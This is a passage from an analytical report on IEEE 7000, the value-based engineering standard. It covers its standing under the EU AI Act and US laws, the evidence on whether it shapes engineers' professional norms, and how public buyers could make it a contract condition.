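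The Commission starts work on a harmonised standard by sending a request to the European standards organizations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Experts who joined through their national standards bodies then write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

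Once that happens, authorities have to presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

Suppose an authority suspects that the company's applicant-screening tool treats people with gaps in their CVs unfairly. If the company had followed a cited standard on risk management, the authority would have to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. If the company had followed only IEEE 7000, it would have to explain, requirement by requirement, how its records satisfy the Act. It might well succeed, since the Act lets providers prove compliance in other ways, but it would bear the expense of making its case and the risk of losing. For a large company, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15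 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

IEEE can't give its standards this status because it isn't one of the three European organizations. Publication by ISO and IEC doesn't confer it by itself either. CEN and CENELEC have agreements that let them adopt an ISO or IEC standard in full, and Soler Garrido and colleagues thought the joint edition of IEEE 7000 would make this easier. The Commission would still have to cite the European version. It has not cited EN 18274, a European standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

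The Commission has already turned down a better-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, after deciding that its goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires. It asked for a new standard instead. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, gives a more general reason. Existing international standards on AI tend to protect the objectives of the organization using the AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage the risk that a biased credit model damages its reputation very well without making applicants any better off.

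IEEE 7000 meets the brief's criteria fairly well. It addresses one product at a time, starts from the people the product affects, and contains requirements, whereas the brief excludes documents that only make recommendations. The Joint Research Centre had examined the standard in detail a year earlier and reached a similar view.

### How the Joint Research Centre scored IEEE's documents

Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre wrote their 2023 review to help the European standards bodies plan their work for the Act. They examined five IEEE standards, some still in draft, and three sets of IEEE certification criteria. Two experts read each document separately, using the same questionnaire, and then met to agree on a joint assessment. Other members of the team compared the three most relevant standards with the work of ISO and IEC.

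For each article of the proposed Act that a document addressed, the experts agreed on a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 meant that the document covered the whole article in the right amount of detail. The score roughly multiplies breadth by depth, so a document that dealt with three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get about 0.56. These are the results for the four documents in the 7000 series, with a dash where the experts gave no score:

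| Requirement | IEEE 7000 | Draft of IEEE 7001 | Draft of IEEE 7003 | IEEE 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance (Article 10) | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information for users (Article 13) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
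| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | – | – | 0.12 | – |
| Quality management (Article 17) | – | – | – | 0.12 |

Soler Garrido and colleagues warn readers not to rely on the scores alone. The scores come from discussion between two people and refer to a proposal that lawmakers were still negotiating. A score of 0.56 doesn't mean that a company using IEEE 7000 is 56% compliant, since it may meet some parts of Article 9 completely and have nothing for others.

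Still, 0.56 is a good result for a standard that IEEE finished within weeks of the Commission's first proposal and that its volunteers didn't write for this law. The reviewers considered IEEE 7000 mature. They liked that it makes teams consult stakeholders, consider the product's intended purpose and deal with risks systematically. They also expected compliance to be easy to verify, because the standard specifies the evidence in detail and makes every ethical requirement traceable. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, did worse. It consists mostly of advice, so it gives an assessor little to check, and it deals with the risks organizations face.

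The reviewers found three main gaps. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, but IEEE 7000 concentrates on the early stages, with little on deployment and nothing that amounts to monitoring a product on the market. It also lacks detail on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or from models whose workings nobody can follow. Finally, a team would have to look elsewhere to learn which technical controls work against those risks.

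The last gap is that the standard is neutral about values. The reviewers note that its users are supposed to give priority to legal requirements. A team can still follow the whole process and end up with ethical criteria that don't match the risks the Act addresses. To judge whether a product respects fundamental rights, an assessor would have to examine the team's choice of values as well as its paperwork. The same weakness would let an organization with bad aims conform to the standard, and it matters more here because a presumption of conformity would then protect the result.

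### What the reviewers wanted from the other drafts

The draft of IEEE 7003 deals only with bias, but it got the same score for risk management as IEEE 7000. It makes up for its narrow subject by covering the whole life of a system, including checks for performance drift once the system is in use. The reviewers recommended it as a priority source. Bias has no article of its own in the Act but affects nearly all of the high-risk requirements, and ISO and IEC had little more than an outline of their own specification on treating it.

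The draft of IEEE 7001 had the highest score of all, 0.75 for record-keeping. Standards for logging in ordinary software already existed, but the reviewers had seen hardly anything on how to record an AI system's decisions and internal states so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. Oddly, the draft scored lower than IEEE 7000 on transparency. Article 13 requires instructions containing specific information about a system, while the draft mainly covers how to explain the system's behaviour.

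The lower transparency levels in IEEE 7001 were the useful ones for legal purposes. The Act doesn't require every high-risk system to explain its decisions, and the Commission had requested methods that were already robust. Some of the higher levels depended on research techniques whose explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A company that aimed for the top level could do a lot of work that the law doesn't require and still have gaps in its instructions for use.

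Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended that the European bodies look for ways to use all three texts, either by adopting them or by incorporating suitable passages.

### The standards Europe wrote instead

A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, is responsible for the AI standards. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité. For most of the subjects on which IEEE's texts had scored well, the committee has its own draft:

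| Subject | European draft, July 2026 | IEEE document the reviewers had recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | IEEE 7000 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft of IEEE 7001 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft of IEEE 7001 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft of IEEE 7001 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft of IEEE 7003 |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. None of the titles on Portail Qualité's list of the committee's major standards indicates an adopted IEEE standard, though the drafters may have borrowed ideas or wording from IEEE without the titles showing it. The committee is also preparing a checklist of AI risks, which would fill one of the gaps the reviewers found in IEEE 7000.

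The first standard published to support the Act was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organizations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

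EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act at that point. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the rest as still under development. A company that follows EN 18286 can rely on the presumption of conformity for its quality management system. But prEN 18228 is still a draft, so the company has to show by other means that it has a particular product's risks under control.

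Article 9, for which IEEE 7000 is most useful, has no harmonised standard yet. A company preparing for it now can therefore use IEEE 7000 without giving up a presumption of conformity that another standard could have provided. That will change if the Commission cites the finished version of prEN 18228. A company with a limited budget will then choose the European standard because it offers protection in a dispute. It might keep IEEE 7000 for the early stakeholder work, particularly if the European standard requires providers to identify risks to fundamental rights but doesn't give them a method. The Joint Research Centre's brief allows for such a gap. Under the brief, a standard should contain clear requirements on processes and outcomes, and tests with suitable metrics and thresholds, but isn't expected to prescribe how every risk is treated.

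How these texts are written matters more once they can shift the burden of proof. Anyone could attend the IEEE 7000 working group's meetings, but experts must apply to join JTC 21 through a national standards body. The EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that AI standards are developed transparently, inclusively and accountably. According to an Ombudsman document, demands in the case included publishing the technical committees' minutes and working documents and representing society's interests in a more balanced way. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced the outcome on 27 November. Public working documents would also let outsiders check how much JTC 21 has taken from IEEE.

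In October 2026, the European Commission proposed a reform that would speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

### When the high-risk duties apply

The late standards have delayed the law itself. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Joint Research Centre's brief had reported in 2024 that committee members often struggled to agree even on which standards to write and what each should cover.

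Companies were due to meet most of the high-risk requirements from August 2026. EU lawmakers then postponed them with the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and gives the missing standards as one reason. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and also simplified the documentation duties of smaller companies. The dates are now as follows:

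| Systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use | Applicant screening, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product | AI safety components in lifts | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, the applicant-screening company faces no penalty under these rules for poor risk management, whatever standard it uses. The retailer with the location app may never face one, because helping customers find staff is not among the high-risk uses. IEEE 7000 applies to products of every kind, and even a complete set of harmonised standards would not cover most of them.

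Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard either, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It refers them to a code of practice, which helps them comply but doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

### A Value Register as evidence under Article 9

A provider that has used IEEE 7000 can still show its records to an authority. The comparison below matches the main duties in Article 9, paraphrased, with the records that a thorough team would have from IEEE 7000 and Value-based Engineering (VBE).

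| Duty under Article 9 | What the team could show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Workshop results, core values, threats | Rights that no participant raised and the team overlooked |
| Consider the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Concept of operations, input from critics and hackers | Misuse discovered after launch |
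| Take measures and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Controls and residual risks, with signatures | Reasons that refer to the Act's own criteria |
| Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | EVRs with thresholds, test results | Technical tests of the model |
| Repeat the process throughout the system's life | Updates to the register, if the team continued it | A planned routine for monitoring and review |

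For the applicant-screening tool, most of this would help the company, since many others would have nothing comparable to show.

But the register also shows that the company missed its own threshold for reading applicants' explanations. An authority would want to know why the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, and recording the risk does not explain that. The company would need to improve the control or give a good reason for selling the tool as it is.

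### US state laws that give credit for a framework

Some American lawmakers instead leave the writing of standards to others and give a company a defence if it has followed a recognized one.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against people. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or with "another nationally or internationally recognized" risk management framework for AI systems.

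The Texas act doesn't name IEEE 7000, so a company would have to argue that the standard fits the general wording. Two points support that argument: its adoption by ISO and IEC is good evidence of international recognition, and one of its five processes is about risk. But IEEE 7000 is a process for designing products of all kinds, and it covers the management of AI risks only in part, as the European reviewers found. A lawyer would probably advise the company to follow the NIST profile, which the act names, and treat IEEE 7000 as an addition. The defence also gives less protection than it seems to, because liability under the act depends on intent, and a company that only made an honest mistake would often not have broken it.

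Colorado went further in its AI Act of 2024, which as passed required companies that use high-risk systems to have a risk management programme. The act named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks, and accepted other recognized frameworks if they were at least substantially equivalent. It also offered a defence to companies that followed one of these frameworks and found and corrected their own violations. IEEE 7000 would have had trouble meeting the equivalence test because it has no process for the period after launch. Lawmakers postponed the act in 2025 to allow time for revisions, so a company would have to check the current text before relying on these provisions.

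Laws of this type give companies a reason to use some framework, but they mostly favor the ones they name. A company could argue that the general phrase at the end of the list covers IEEE 7000, but it bears the risk that a court disagrees.

### Reasonable care

A standard can also matter in a lawsuit even when no statute mentions it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. American courts generally let both sides use industry standards as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but do not treat them as decisive.

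In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a weather warning and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A claimant could apply the same reasoning to IEEE 7000 and argue that software companies ought to consult the people their products affect, even if most don't. The comparison is weak because everyone understood how a radio would have saved the barges, while nobody has yet shown that teams using IEEE 7000 release safer products than other teams. The claimant would also have to prove that the process would have prevented the particular harm. An expert witness could say that a workshop might have identified the problem, but the company would still have had to act on it.

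Negligence law mainly compensates people for physical injury and damage to property. A rejected job applicant has usually suffered neither and would do better to sue under discrimination law.

If a company that used IEEE 7000 is sued, its Value Register can help either side. In the telemedicine example, the register shows that the team tested and improved its consent screen, but also that more than a quarter of the participants over 75 still misunderstood the transfer and that a retest was due. If the company launched without the retest and an elderly patient was harmed by a transfer she hadn't understood, her lawyer could use the register to prove that the company knew about the risk.

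This may tempt companies to keep the register vague or avoid the process. That would be a mistake for a company that intends to fix the problems it finds, because a record of a problem and its solution is about the best evidence of care there is. The register is a liability if the company doesn't intend to fix them.

### False claims of conformance

A company that falsely claims to conform to IEEE 7000 can get into legal trouble. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It has done so against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary privacy programmes such as the EU–US Privacy Shield, even though no law required them to join. The same principle would apply to a company that advertised its conformance to IEEE 7000 without consulting any stakeholders.

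EU consumer law bans misleading claims too. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes displaying a quality mark without authorization and falsely claiming that a private body has approved a product. A company that put the CertifAIEd mark on an app without a certificate would clearly be doing the first of these. A false claim to have followed IEEE 7000 involves no mark and no approval, so an authority would probably have to show that the claim misled consumers and could affect their decisions. That could be difficult, since few people choose an app because of an IEEE standard.

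A company commits itself to definite requirements if it says its system "conforms to IEEE 7000", but to almost nothing if it says the system was "inspired by IEEE 7000", so marketing departments have a reason to prefer the weaker wording.

These rules apply only to companies that make a claim, so a company that makes an honest attempt to follow IEEE 7000 and overstates it a little takes on a legal risk that competitors who never mention the standard don't have. It can limit that risk by stating exactly what it did, for example that it consulted twelve recent applicants, set thresholds for nine requirements and has met eight of them.

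## Professional norms: does a standard change what engineers do?

Companies have little legal reason to choose IEEE 7000, so the argument depends more on its second premise, that professional norms influence what engineers do. A professional norm is something engineers expect of one another even if no law or manager requires it. Most programmers, for example, would be embarrassed if colleagues found out they stored customers' passwords in plain text. IEEE 7000 would have a similar influence if developers were as embarrassed to build an applicant-screening tool without talking to any applicants.

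A standard can turn into a norm in four steps:

1. Universities and employers teach it.
2. Engineers come to see it as part of doing the job competently.
3. An engineer whose manager wants to skip it can object on professional grounds, and not just as a matter of personal opinion.
4. Colleagues notice when someone skips it, and that person's reputation suffers.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. For example, a developer gains little by citing a standard that nobody else in the meeting has heard of.

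### Whether engineers learn about it

Students in Vienna have learned VBE, and IEEE offers a course on ethics in AI system design, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* page. Most engineers, however, have had little such training. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, who widely recognized transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few of the practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

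*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers work such as testing models for bias, explaining their decisions and documenting their development. In more than 120 of the studies, researchers found that practitioners lacked the knowledge or training to do this work well, even if it was their job. Some tried to remove bias by deleting people's sex from the data, although other variables can stand in for it. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

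Business leaders also cited gaps in knowledge and training as the most common obstacle to responsible AI in a survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The share who named these gaps rose from 51% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Part of the rise may be because more organizations are now trying to practice responsible AI. The share with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% over the same year.

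Lecturers could teach IEEE 7000 in existing requirements engineering courses, a regular part of many degrees, without adding a separate ethics module, because the standard turns values into requirements. According to Deng and colleagues, several software engineering researchers want to extend these courses to fairness and transparency.

### Whether it counts as competent practice

Ideas of competent practice have clearly changed. In studies from before 2023, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In more recent studies, practitioners know about these concerns, companies have created dedicated roles, and some developers describe fairness testing as a habit. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

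Professional bodies don't seem to have caused much of this. In the United States and Britain, practitioners often first learned about responsible AI when their company introduced a policy. In continental Europe, they often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Australia is more encouraging for a voluntary standard, because the government's non-binding AI ethics principles influenced practitioners there.

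The AI Index survey also asked what influenced organizations' decisions about responsible AI. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Influence | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not offered | 36% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Not offered | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
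| Other | 7% | 4% |
| None | 17% | 12% |

The survey can't settle how many organizations IEEE 7000 influences, because the standard was not one of the options. Only 4% chose "other", but respondents apparently tend to overlook anything that isn't on the list. In 2024 the list also left out ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, and only 7% chose "other", though both documents already existed. A year later, when both were listed, about a third of respondents chose each.

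The survey shows that a voluntary standard can matter, since nobody has to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. But the respondents were business leaders, so their answers are evidence about company policy, not about what engineers expect of one another.

### The ACM experiment

If a norm gives engineers grounds to object, reminding them of it should affect what they say they would do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

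Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the ACM code was the backbone, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. All participants then read 11 short dilemmas in random order, about matters such as collecting user data, honesty to customers and reporting wrongdoing. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

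The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. The researchers had tracked the students' use of the website, and leaving out the two who had neither opened the code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page didn't change the result.

One dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen scandal, involved software that evades a test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who had the code of ethics (43%) would have built it, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%). None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to build the software, and the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

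The experiment is good evidence that showing people a code once doesn't have a large effect, but it can't rule out a smaller one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the groups had to differ by roughly 20 percentage points on a question for the difference to be statistically significant, and by more after the correction for testing 11 questions. On the question about reporting, 71% of the professionals shown the code and 59% of those not shown it gave the same answer, and the experiment could easily miss a real difference of that size.

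The comparison group was also told that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code added to that message. Participants only said what they would do, without facing a deadline or a manager. Outside the experiment, the code would first have to reach developers, and only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had one.

The study was a variation on a 1998 experiment in which company codes had no effect on business students. Results from other fields are mixed, and several experiments found that people make fewer unethical decisions when they have a code. No direct replication with software developers seems to have appeared since 2018. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions, but experiments in this area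 are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies, while 106 used interviews.

### What colleagues can see

Hardly any direct evidence exists on the fourth step, and there are reasons to expect little from it. A colleague who reviews a program will see that it stores passwords as plain text, but can't tell from the program that its engineers skipped a workshop.

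Colleagues on a project could notice a missing Value Register if they knew who was supposed to keep it. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, it was unclear who was responsible for documentation, and different teams documented different things.

### Why a process might do better than a code

The experiment tested a code of ethics, so it doesn't show that IEEE 7000 has no effect. A developer with a code still has to recognize a problem, decide what the code implies and raise the matter alone. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites earlier findings that such codes often lack guidance people can act on. One study in *On the Efficiency of Ethics* covers three Finnish healthcare start-ups whose staff sometimes voiced ethical concerns but had no clear way to address them in the product. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) reports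 that practitioners consider AI ethics important but don't take it into account in their work.

IEEE 7000 supplies much of what is missing in these cases. A team that follows it sets aside time for ethical questions, gives someone such as the Value Lead the job of raising them, and records the answers. If a developer of the screening tool suspects that it is unfair to people with gaps in their CVs, she can say so in a workshop held for that purpose, and her manager has to record the decision. This takes less courage than raising the concern with only a code of ethics behind her, when she would have to interrupt a planning meeting about something else.

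This argument is convincing for companies that have adopted the standard, but an engineer usually can't adopt it alone. She can read the ACM code in her own time, but only her employer can pay for workshops and give a colleague time to run them. The process therefore depends more on managers' willingness than on individual engineers' resolve.

Employers can also weaken a process after adopting it. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared their ethics work was becoming a box-ticking exercise because they had too little time for it. In a few companies, however, good documentation had become one measure of performance, and people kept working on it even though it was laborious.

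### No licence to lose

The main objection to relying on professional norms is that employers set the priorities and software engineers have little protection if they resist. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Practitioners met resistance from managers when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and some colleagues chose projects with better resources. Start-ups generally had even less time for this work than large companies.

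Some practitioners persuaded their managers, often by citing regulation and sometimes by citing customers' demands or the company's reputation. These arguments work because they concern what the company could lose, so an appeal to professional norms is weaker if the company loses nothing by ignoring it.

Engineers who design buildings are in a stronger position. American states license them, and an owner generally can't get a permit for a large building without a licensed engineer's seal on the plans. An engineer can therefore refuse to approve a design that doesn't meet the building code, and any replacement the owner hires would risk their own licence by approving it.

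In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel connections that failed could carry far less than the city's building code required. Missouri's licensing authorities found that the two engineers responsible for the structural design had been grossly negligent, and both lost their licences in the state. The authorities could compare the design with a written requirement and stop the engineers from practising in Missouri.

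Most software engineers don't need a licence. The body that writes the American licensing exams introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after fewer than a hundred people had taken it. Without the protection of licensing, engineers may not report their concerns outside the company. At Volkswagen, according to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers objected to the emissions software but told only management, not the authorities.

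Licensing software engineers wouldn't automatically make IEEE 7000 enforceable. The building code mattered in Kansas City because it was law and set load requirements that engineers could check by calculation. A licensing board would first need a rule requiring engineers to use IEEE 7000. Even then, it would find it much harder to decide whether a team had consulted enough stakeholders than to check a load.

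### What IEEE can do to its members

IEEE can discipline its own members, though it isn't a licensing board. Its bylaws provide for expulsion, suspension, loss of membership grade and censure, with a hearing board and final action by the board of directors (IEEE, 2022). According to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee* page, that committee can start proceedings over an alleged breach of the IEEE Code of Ethics.

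The code names no technical standard. It comes closest to IEEE 7000 in its first part, where members promise to "strive to comply with ethical design and sustainable development practices". Someone could argue that the standard describes such a practice, but "strive" is a weak commitment and IEEE calls the use of its standards wholly voluntary. A member would be very unlikely to face sanctions just for ignoring IEEE 7000, but might face them for lying about having followed it, because the code also requires honesty.

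IEEE members agree, in the last part of the code (IEEE, 2020), to support colleagues in following it and not to retaliate against people who report violations. This could help an engineer whose manager is also a member. But IEEE can't order a company to reinstate someone, and most of the world's software developers don't belong to IEEE.

Expulsion is also a milder penalty than losing a licence, because the engineer can keep working. Some members may avoid it by leaving first. The *Disciplinary Regulations* (2024) of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, let one of its directors decide whether to continue or drop a case if the person's membership ends during it, even through resignation.

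### Attempts to build a profession

Several groups are trying to define who is qualified to do ethics work on AI. A recognized profession would help with all four steps, because it would have its own courses, a shared idea of good work and members who know one another.

| Document or programme | Subject | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd professional certification | Individuals' knowledge of AI ethics | Available |
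| EN 18274:2026 | Competence of AI ethicists | Published |
| CWA 18398 | Job and education profiles for AI professionals | Published |
| P7999.1 | Qualification of individuals for ethics oversight | In development |
| P7999.2 | Certification of organizations for ethics oversight | In development |

IEEE's certification for individuals is part of the same programme as its product mark and covers the same four subjects. A certificate can show a customer that someone has studied those subjects, but not that the person has led a team in applying IEEE 7000.

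EN 18274 is the most detailed attempt to describe the ethicist's job. The September 2025 draft from CEN-CENELEC covers eleven competences, including ethical reasoning, mediation, auditing and stakeholder management. It requires ethicists to demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, but sets no levels of proficiency. The draft is meant to be a basis for certification, and it recommends that ethicists promote the team roles in IEEE 7000. If an employer's ethicist followed this recommendation, someone on staff would be arguing for parts of IEEE 7000.

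The draft gives ethicists little power, since they advise and the organization's leaders make the final decisions. Their contract must secure their independence, but they must also keep the company's information strictly confidential. They should also protect whistle-blowers, which may be difficult if their employer treats the problem as a trade secret. An ethicist working on the screening tool could tell the managers that rejecting applicants without reading their explanations is unfair. If the managers disagreed, she might be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

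The other European document is broader, covering AI work in general and not just ethics. CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* (2026) presents CWA 18398 as a common reference for AI jobs and the education they require. The agreement could help universities decide what to teach. In July 2026 Portail Qualité also listed a planned European guide to help organizations improve their skills in AI ethics.

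P7999, IEEE's project on ethics oversight, has two further parts. P7999.1 would set requirements for people who oversee particular applications, such as medicine or self-driving cars, and P7999.2 concerns certificates for organizations. In the 2025 interview published by IEEE, a volunteer said the group would work on the main standard first. IEEE lists all three as under development.

The volunteer argues that executives can't easily set up ethics teams because few universities offer suitable programmes and there is no common measure of what an AI ethicist should know. The volunteer also argues that the high turnover of ethics staff at large technology companies isn't due to a lack of effort or desire. A shared qualification would make hiring easier. But the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed point to understaffing, insecure jobs and burnout. A certificate doesn't fix those problems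 or stop a company from cutting its ethics team to save money.

### Whether anyone has to hire them

Neither EN 18274 nor the AI Act requires a company to employ an AI ethicist. The draft of EN 18274 leaves organizations "complete discretion" over the responsibilities of their ethics function. The finished CEN-CENELEC standard took effect in Estonia on 17 August 2026, and the national catalogue there lists no directive or regulation connected with it.

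Companies do hire people for related work. In the AI Index survey, the share of organizations that gave main responsibility for AI governance to dedicated roles rose from 14% in 2024 to 17% in 2025. Information security had main responsibility in 21% of organizations, risk and compliance in 19%, engineering in 8%, and internal audit or ethics in 5%. The people in charge are therefore more likely to know about security or compliance than about eliciting values from stakeholders, though they could learn.

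The GDPR requires public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The employer can't dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job, and the officer reports to the highest level of management. An AI ethicist has such protection only if the employer agrees to put it in the contract.

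## Procurement: when a buyer makes the standard a condition

A customer that spends enough can make a company follow IEEE 7000, which the company's own engineers can rarely do. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to certify their plants to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, within a few years. A supplier that refused risked losing its largest customer. Buyers can therefore make a standard binding, and some do. Whether they do so with IEEE 7000 depends on what they put in their tenders and contracts.

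### From a voluntary text to an obligation

A city that wants to buy the applicant-screening tool for its own call centre can start by including IEEE 7000 in the tender, either as a condition that every bidder must meet or as a criterion that earns points.

If the buyer awards points for using the standard, the weight matters a great deal, and a city that gives ethics only 5% will probably end up buying the cheaper product. Suppose price is worth 50 points, and the cheapest bid gets all of them while the others get proportionally fewer. Supplier A bids €200,000 and has never used IEEE 7000. Supplier B has a good Value Register but bids €230,000, so it gets 43.5 points for price. If the bids are otherwise equal, A wins by 1.5 points when the register is worth 5 points, and B wins by 3.5 when it is worth 10.

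The criterion only affects who wins. To bind the winner, the city also has to put the requirement in the contract, state what evidence the supplier must hand over on delivery, reserve a right to check that evidence, and specify what happens if something is missing. An invented clause for the screening tool could look like this:

1. The Supplier shall keep a Value Register for the Product under ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022 or an equivalent process, and shall give the Buyer a complete copy 20 working days before acceptance.
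2. For each ethical value requirement, the Register shall state the threshold agreed in Annex A, the test, the result, the remaining risk and the person who accepted it.
3. The Supplier shall consult at least 12 recent job applicants, whom an organization independent of the Supplier shall nominate.
4. The Buyer or its auditor may inspect the underlying records and repeat any test once a year and after every change of the underlying model.
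5. If a record is missing or the Product misses a threshold in a test, the Supplier shall correct this within 30 days. Until then the Buyer may withhold 15% of the fees. After 90 days it may end the contract.
6. The Supplier shall report new risks promptly. Reporting a risk in good faith is not in itself a breach.

The city agrees on the thresholds before it signs. The last item is included because a supplier that loses money for each risk it records will record fewer risks.

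The right to test again after a change of model comes from a new AI contract clause of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government. The clause combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, advises private buyers to copy this structure, though they can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

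### What the city could verify

| The supplier's claim | What the city can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| "We consulted 12 applicants" | The attendance list, and a phone call to some of them | Whether the team took their remarks seriously |
| "Recruiters read 95% of explanations before they reject anyone" | Logs of when recruiters opened an explanation and when they decided | Whether they read it with an open mind |
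| "The values shaped the design" | Dated versions of the register and the software | Whether the team would have built the same product anyway |
| "The tool treats applicants with respect" | Complaints, and interviews with applicants | A measured quantity of respect |

The last row is a limit of the method itself. Spiekermann and Winkler give the example of a care robot that films an elderly person in an embarrassing moment. Nobody can measure objectively how much dignity that person has lost. The city could collect applicants' accounts of their experiences, but a supplier would resist a contract that let the city withhold payment based on those accounts.

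The text of the register is weaker evidence than it was in 2021, because a language model can now write a plausible one in minutes. The city would learn more from the dated versions and from phoning the twelve applicants. If none of them remembers a workshop, the clause has worked, because the city now has evidence that no workshop took place.

This works best when the city commissions the software. If it buys a finished product, the design stage that IEEE 7000 covers is over, and the city can only ask for a register that already exists. A supplier that writes one afterwards to win the contract will be describing decisions it made for other reasons.

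### IEEE's standard for buyers

IEEE has a separate standard for buyers, IEEE 3119-2025, on procuring AI and automated decision systems. The 177-page standard came out in May 2025. Unlike IEEE 7000, it isn't free, and one reseller charges €167 for the PDF. According to its scope statement (IEEE, 2025), it gives government bodies common definitions and a process for buying AI in the public interest. It covers six processes, shown here with invented examples for the city.

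| Process | Question for the buyer | The screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | What is wrong, and is AI the right remedy? | The city gets 3,000 applications a year and takes ten weeks to answer. Two more recruiters might solve that |
| Solicitation preparation | What must bidders disclose and offer? | Results for applicants with career gaps, and records of who took part in the design |
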